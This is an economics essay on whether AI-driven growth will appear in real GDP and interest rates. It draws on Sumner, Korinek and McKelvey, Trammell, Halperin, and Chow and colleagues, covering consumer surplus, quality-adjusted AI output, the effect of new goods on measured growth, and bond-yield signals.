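Even if AI removed every bottleneck, real GDP might grow much more slowly than people's lives improved. GDP counts what people buy at the price they pay. If a customer would pay $100 a month for an AI model but the company charges $20, GDP counts the $20 but not the other $80, which economists call consumer surplus. If the model is free, GDP records no purchase.

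Most people use AI for free. About 97% of ChatGPT's 400 million weekly users paid nothing, according to *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025). Companies do pay for AI, but as an input, like the flour in a loaf of bread, so it raises GDP only if they then sell more or better products.

Economists estimate consumer surplus by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give up a product. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson that Americans gained $97 billion in consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google earned about $7 billion from it in the United States that year. The surplus has grown since. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues found in *What is generative AI worth?* that between March and July 2026 the growth came from new users, while the value to each user fell slightly.

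Although $97 billion is far more than $7 billion, it is only a third of 1% of American GDP. If statisticians had added all of it to GDP in a single year, growth that year would have been about 0.3 percentage points higher.

### Sumner's doubts about real GDP

Sumner's more basic complaint is that nobody can say exactly what real GDP measures. According to the official figures he cited on Econlib (2014), prices in the United States had risen about sixfold since 1964 and real GDP per person had grown by about 150%. He called the official estimate "no worse than any other number pulled out of thin air". He thought one could argue just as well that there had been no inflation, and supported this with the kind of comparison he later made between his daughter's salary today and in 1959. He thought one could also argue that the whole rise in incomes was inflation, since Americans did not seem any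 happier.

Sumner does not think statisticians are missing much growth. In February 2019, also on Econlib, he noted that official figures showed television prices falling by about 98% since 1959. Since people still spent a few hundred dollars on a set, the figures implied that a modern one was about 50 times as good. Sumner enjoyed his new 77-inch television but doubted that it gave him 50 times as much pleasure. He concluded that if growth is supposed to measure well-being, the statistics probably overstate it.

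In a later Econlib post, Sumner conceded that he was partly exaggerating when he called inflation "almost meaningless". He now agreed with Keynes that the price level and real output are vague concepts but still useful for rough comparisons. An economy that grows by 10% a year for a decade ends up more than twice as large as one that grows by 2%. That difference is big enough to show up in a rough comparison, so Sumner can distrust the statistic and still forecast it without contradicting himself.

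### Explosive growth inside a small sector

AI output is already growing explosively when adjusted for quality. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimated that American spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, or by more than 140% a year. Chips also improved, and better algorithms let small models match older, larger ones. As a result, the price of a given level of AI performance fell by about 94% a year, so a dollar bought roughly 16 times as much as it had a year earlier.

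Spending rose 2.4-fold in a year and each dollar bought 16 times as much, so the amount of work AI did for its users grew about 39-fold. Research and training of new models, which use the other half of AI computing, grew more slowly. The combined quality-adjusted output of both halves grew by 2,290% in 2024 and 2,271% in 2025.

Very little of this appears in GDP. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the AI sector added about $250 billion of value in 2025, which is less than 1% of the economy and roughly equal to the revenue of American passenger airlines. Prices fell almost as fast as output rose, as happened with computer chips for decades. Official statistics do adjust for quality, but much more cautiously, and they rarely show prices falling by even 20–30% a year.

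Korinek and McKelvey calculated that if all of the improvement in AI had passed straight into final products, real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. They call this an upper bound and don't claim that AI is distorting the headline figures much today. Their quality adjustment relies on benchmark scores, and Conversable Economist points out that extra speed and power may be worth little to users beyond a certain point. Sumner's question about televisions is even harder to answer for AI, because official statistics show televisions becoming 50 times as good over 60 years, while Korinek and McKelvey's index shows AI improving 16-fold per dollar in one year.

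The pattern could change if AI replaces workers. Customers would then compare AI's price with a worker's wage rather than with the price of last year's model, and the price might fall more slowly. Korinek and McKelvey warn that growth now missing from GDP could then appear in it suddenly.

### How a new good can slow growth

*GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) describes a problem that better price data would not solve. The problem arises because real growth is an average weighted by spending shares, as in the examples of the Baumol effect.

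In Trammell's example, an economy at first produces only food. Food output grows by 5% a year, so GDP does too. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1% a year. People already have plenty to eat, so they spend more and more of their money on music. By the time music accounts for half of spending, GDP growth has fallen to

(0.5 × 5%) + (0.5 × 1%) = 3%

As music's share approaches 100%, growth falls toward 1%. People have as much food as they would have had otherwise, plus music. A government could raise GDP growth by banning string quartets, but everyone would be worse off.

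The same thing can happen in a fully automated economy. Suppose robots double the output of food every year, while food's share of spending has fallen to 1% and the newer goods that make up the rest grow by 1% a year. GDP then grows by

(0.01 × 100%) + (0.99 × 1%) ≈ 2%

Food output would rise about a thousandfold in ten years, yet GDP growth would be the same as it is today. These numbers are invented, but Trammell gives reasons why output of new goods might grow slowly even when robots make everything. Researchers have to divide their efforts among more products, and producers need time to learn how to make a new one cheaply. Books are already a partial example. Anyone can have unlimited digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* for free, so readers spend their money on new books.

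The Baumol effect comes from services that people have failed to automate, so full automation would end it. Trammell's effect could continue indefinitely, because inventors can always create new goods.

Trammell thinks growth could become astonishingly fast if robots can build more robots, and he gives even odds that it will peak at more than ten times its current rate. That would be far above Sumner's ceiling, though Trammell gives no date. He also sees about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or human company, will hold growth below that level permanently.

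### Missing gains before computers

GDP also left out large benefits long before AI. Krugman mentions the much cleaner air Americans have breathed since 1970 and the fall in infant deaths that followed better sanitation. He doubts that the uncounted gains are bigger now than they were then. If statisticians miss about the same amount of progress in every period, the omission cannot explain why measured growth slowed. Korinek and McKelvey accept earlier findings that the internet's uncounted benefits were real but too small to explain the slowdown, and that the slowdown did not vary across countries as mismeasurement would predict.

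They think AI may turn out differently from free digital services, whose value was limited by the time people had to use them. AI that worked without people would not have that limit.

All this makes Sumner's forecast more likely to be right but less useful for predicting how much people's lives will change. AI could cure major diseases and take over most work without real GDP ever growing by 10% in a year.

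### What interest rates say about expected growth

Interest rates can provide evidence much earlier than GDP, because they depend on what people expect. Somebody who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to save and may want to borrow. If most people feel this way, lenders can charge more. Economists summarize the idea in a simple rule:

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate (the interest rate minus expected inflation) and g is expected growth. The term ρ measures impatience, and γ measures how much people dislike having a lot at some times and little at others. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, expected growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%. Growth of 10%, Sumner's ceiling, gives a real rate of 11%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

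Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this rule to AI in a blog post that they later developed into a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). They argued that fear of extinction would also raise interest rates, since people who expect to die soon have no reason to save. Low long-term rates would therefore suggest that investors expect neither explosive growth nor catastrophe.

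Chow and colleagues checked whether interest rates follow expected growth by comparing the yields on inflation-linked government bonds with later economic growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next ten years, and the same was true over 15 and 20 years in the American and British data. In their data, the American ten-year real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022 corresponded to growth of 2.6% a year over the following decade.

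Chow and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence has limits. The bonds have existed for only a few decades, the periods overlap, and growth in the four countries tends to move together. Real rates in their data also never rose above 5%, so nobody can check whether the relationship would hold for growth of 30%.

### Sumner's post of May 10, 2026

Sumner used similar reasoning in 2019. He wrote that if people really perceived rapid growth in living standards, they would want to move consumption from the future to the present, and he saw little sign that they did.

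Sumner returned to the subject in his May 2026 post relaying Halperin's argument from an interview on the podcast *Macro Musings*. He wrote that the absence of extremely high interest rates "is taken as evidence" that financial markets do not expect explosive growth in the next decade or two. The wording leaves open whether Sumner fully accepts the inference, but he praised Halperin's intuition about which economic models are plausible.

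The more detailed predictions in Sumner's post come from passages he quotes by Halperin, who called a surge like that of the late 1990s "totally plausible" but did not expect growth of 30% within five years. Halperin thought a rapid acceleration was possible in the long run if AI automated nearly all human labor. He said market prices did not reflect an expectation of one in the next five or ten years, and perhaps not in the next 20.

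Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), the full transcript, gives the American 30-year real interest rate behind this argument as 2.75% on March 31, 2026, the day of the recording. Halperin said this was the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within the normal historical range. With the same values of ρ and γ as before, a 2.75% rate implies expected growth of 1.75% a year.

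Halperin also said that growth of 5% would be hard to detect from interest rates, whereas growth above 10% would certainly push them up a lot. Interest rates are therefore useful evidence about Sumner's ceiling, but they can't show whether AI will bring the gradual gains he expects or the fastest sustained growth in modern American history.

Sumner once believed that AI might solve the problem of public debt, and some people still do, though he has changed his mind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Can AI Help the U.S. ‘Grow’ Its Way Out of Debt?* discusses Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement that the country can grow its way out, and puts American debt at about 100% of GDP. At that level, debt rises by roughly one percentage point of GDP a year for every point by which the interest rate exceeds the growth rate, not counting new borrowing for other purposes.

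Sumner quotes Halperin's reply that faster growth would bring in more taxes but also raise the interest rate on new debt. If AI added three percentage points to both growth and interest rates, the gap between them would stay the same. The government would gain for a while because its existing bonds pay the old rates, but those bonds come due in about six years on average. Halperin estimates that growth and interest rates rise roughly one for one, so AI would make the debt neither easier nor harder to pay off.

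### Why rates could stay low before a boom

People can only guess how fast the economy will grow, but the rule assumes that they know. Their uncertainty weakens the signal considerably. A bond pays the same amount whether or not growth explodes. If it explodes, the bond's owner will be so rich that the payment hardly matters. The bond's price today therefore depends mostly on the case in which growth stays slow.

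The table applies this reasoning to an economy that will grow by either 2% or 30% a year, starting now, with ρ and γ as before.

| Chance of 30% growth | 10-year real rate | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 9.3% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 31% | 31% |

A real rate of 2.75% is hard to reconcile with a widespread belief that explosive growth is about to begin. It is much weaker evidence against a belief that such growth has a 10% chance, especially at 30 years. Chow and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in a fuller model that also included the risk of extinction. When they entered the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimates of when transformative AI would arrive, the model still produced rates much higher than in 2022.

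The distribution of the gains also affects interest rates. If a few people expect to become rich and everyone else fears losing their wages, most people may save more, which would push rates down. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the summary of a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, in which AI affects people differently. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Growth in that economy would exceed Sumner's ceiling, and bond yields would not have signaled it in advance.

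Sumner dismisses models of this kind for their assumptions about income distribution, but does not name one or say which assumptions he means. In a fuller answer, Chow and colleagues argue that rich investors have the most influence on asset prices, so rates would rise if those investors expected to become much richer. They also argue that 30% growth could hardly occur without benefiting most of the economy.

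In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi examined American bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields, including those on inflation-linked bonds, fell and stayed lower for weeks, whereas people who expect explosive growth might have predicted a rise. They conclude that investors lowered their expectations of growth, or came to think extreme outcomes such as extinction or an end to scarcity less likely, or both. Changes in uncertainty about growth do not appear to explain the fall.

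The rule also assumes that an extra dollar is worth less to people once they are richer. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI led to new medicines that people badly wanted, for instance, they might save for them, and interest rates would then rise less.

Investors could also be wrong. Chow and colleagues accept this but point out that anyone who knew better could profit by betting that rates would rise. They estimated that such a mistake would leave at least $1 trillion of potential profit in the US government bond market alone. Sumner, who would let a futures market guide the central bank, is unlikely to think that investors have overlooked so much money.

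Technology companies, however, are investing as if they expect a boom. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $381 billion in 2025, and Wachter and Wachter (2026) expected that figure to double in 2026. Their paper, *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, estimates that productivity in the AI sector would need to rise about 2.7-fold for this investment to pay off. One jump of that size would add 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030. Further jumps could raise the gain to 58 points, which would require double-digit growth for several years. These estimates rely on the companies' expectations of future profits, which may be wrong.

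In this model the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, even though long-term growth averages about 7% a year. The simple rule would predict an increase of around five points. The rate rises less because nobody in the model knows whether the later jumps will happen, so investors still value safe bonds highly, and the extra return they demand for holding stocks rises by about three points. If Wachter and Wachter are right, investors could take the possibility of a boom seriously and still accept a real rate close to today's.
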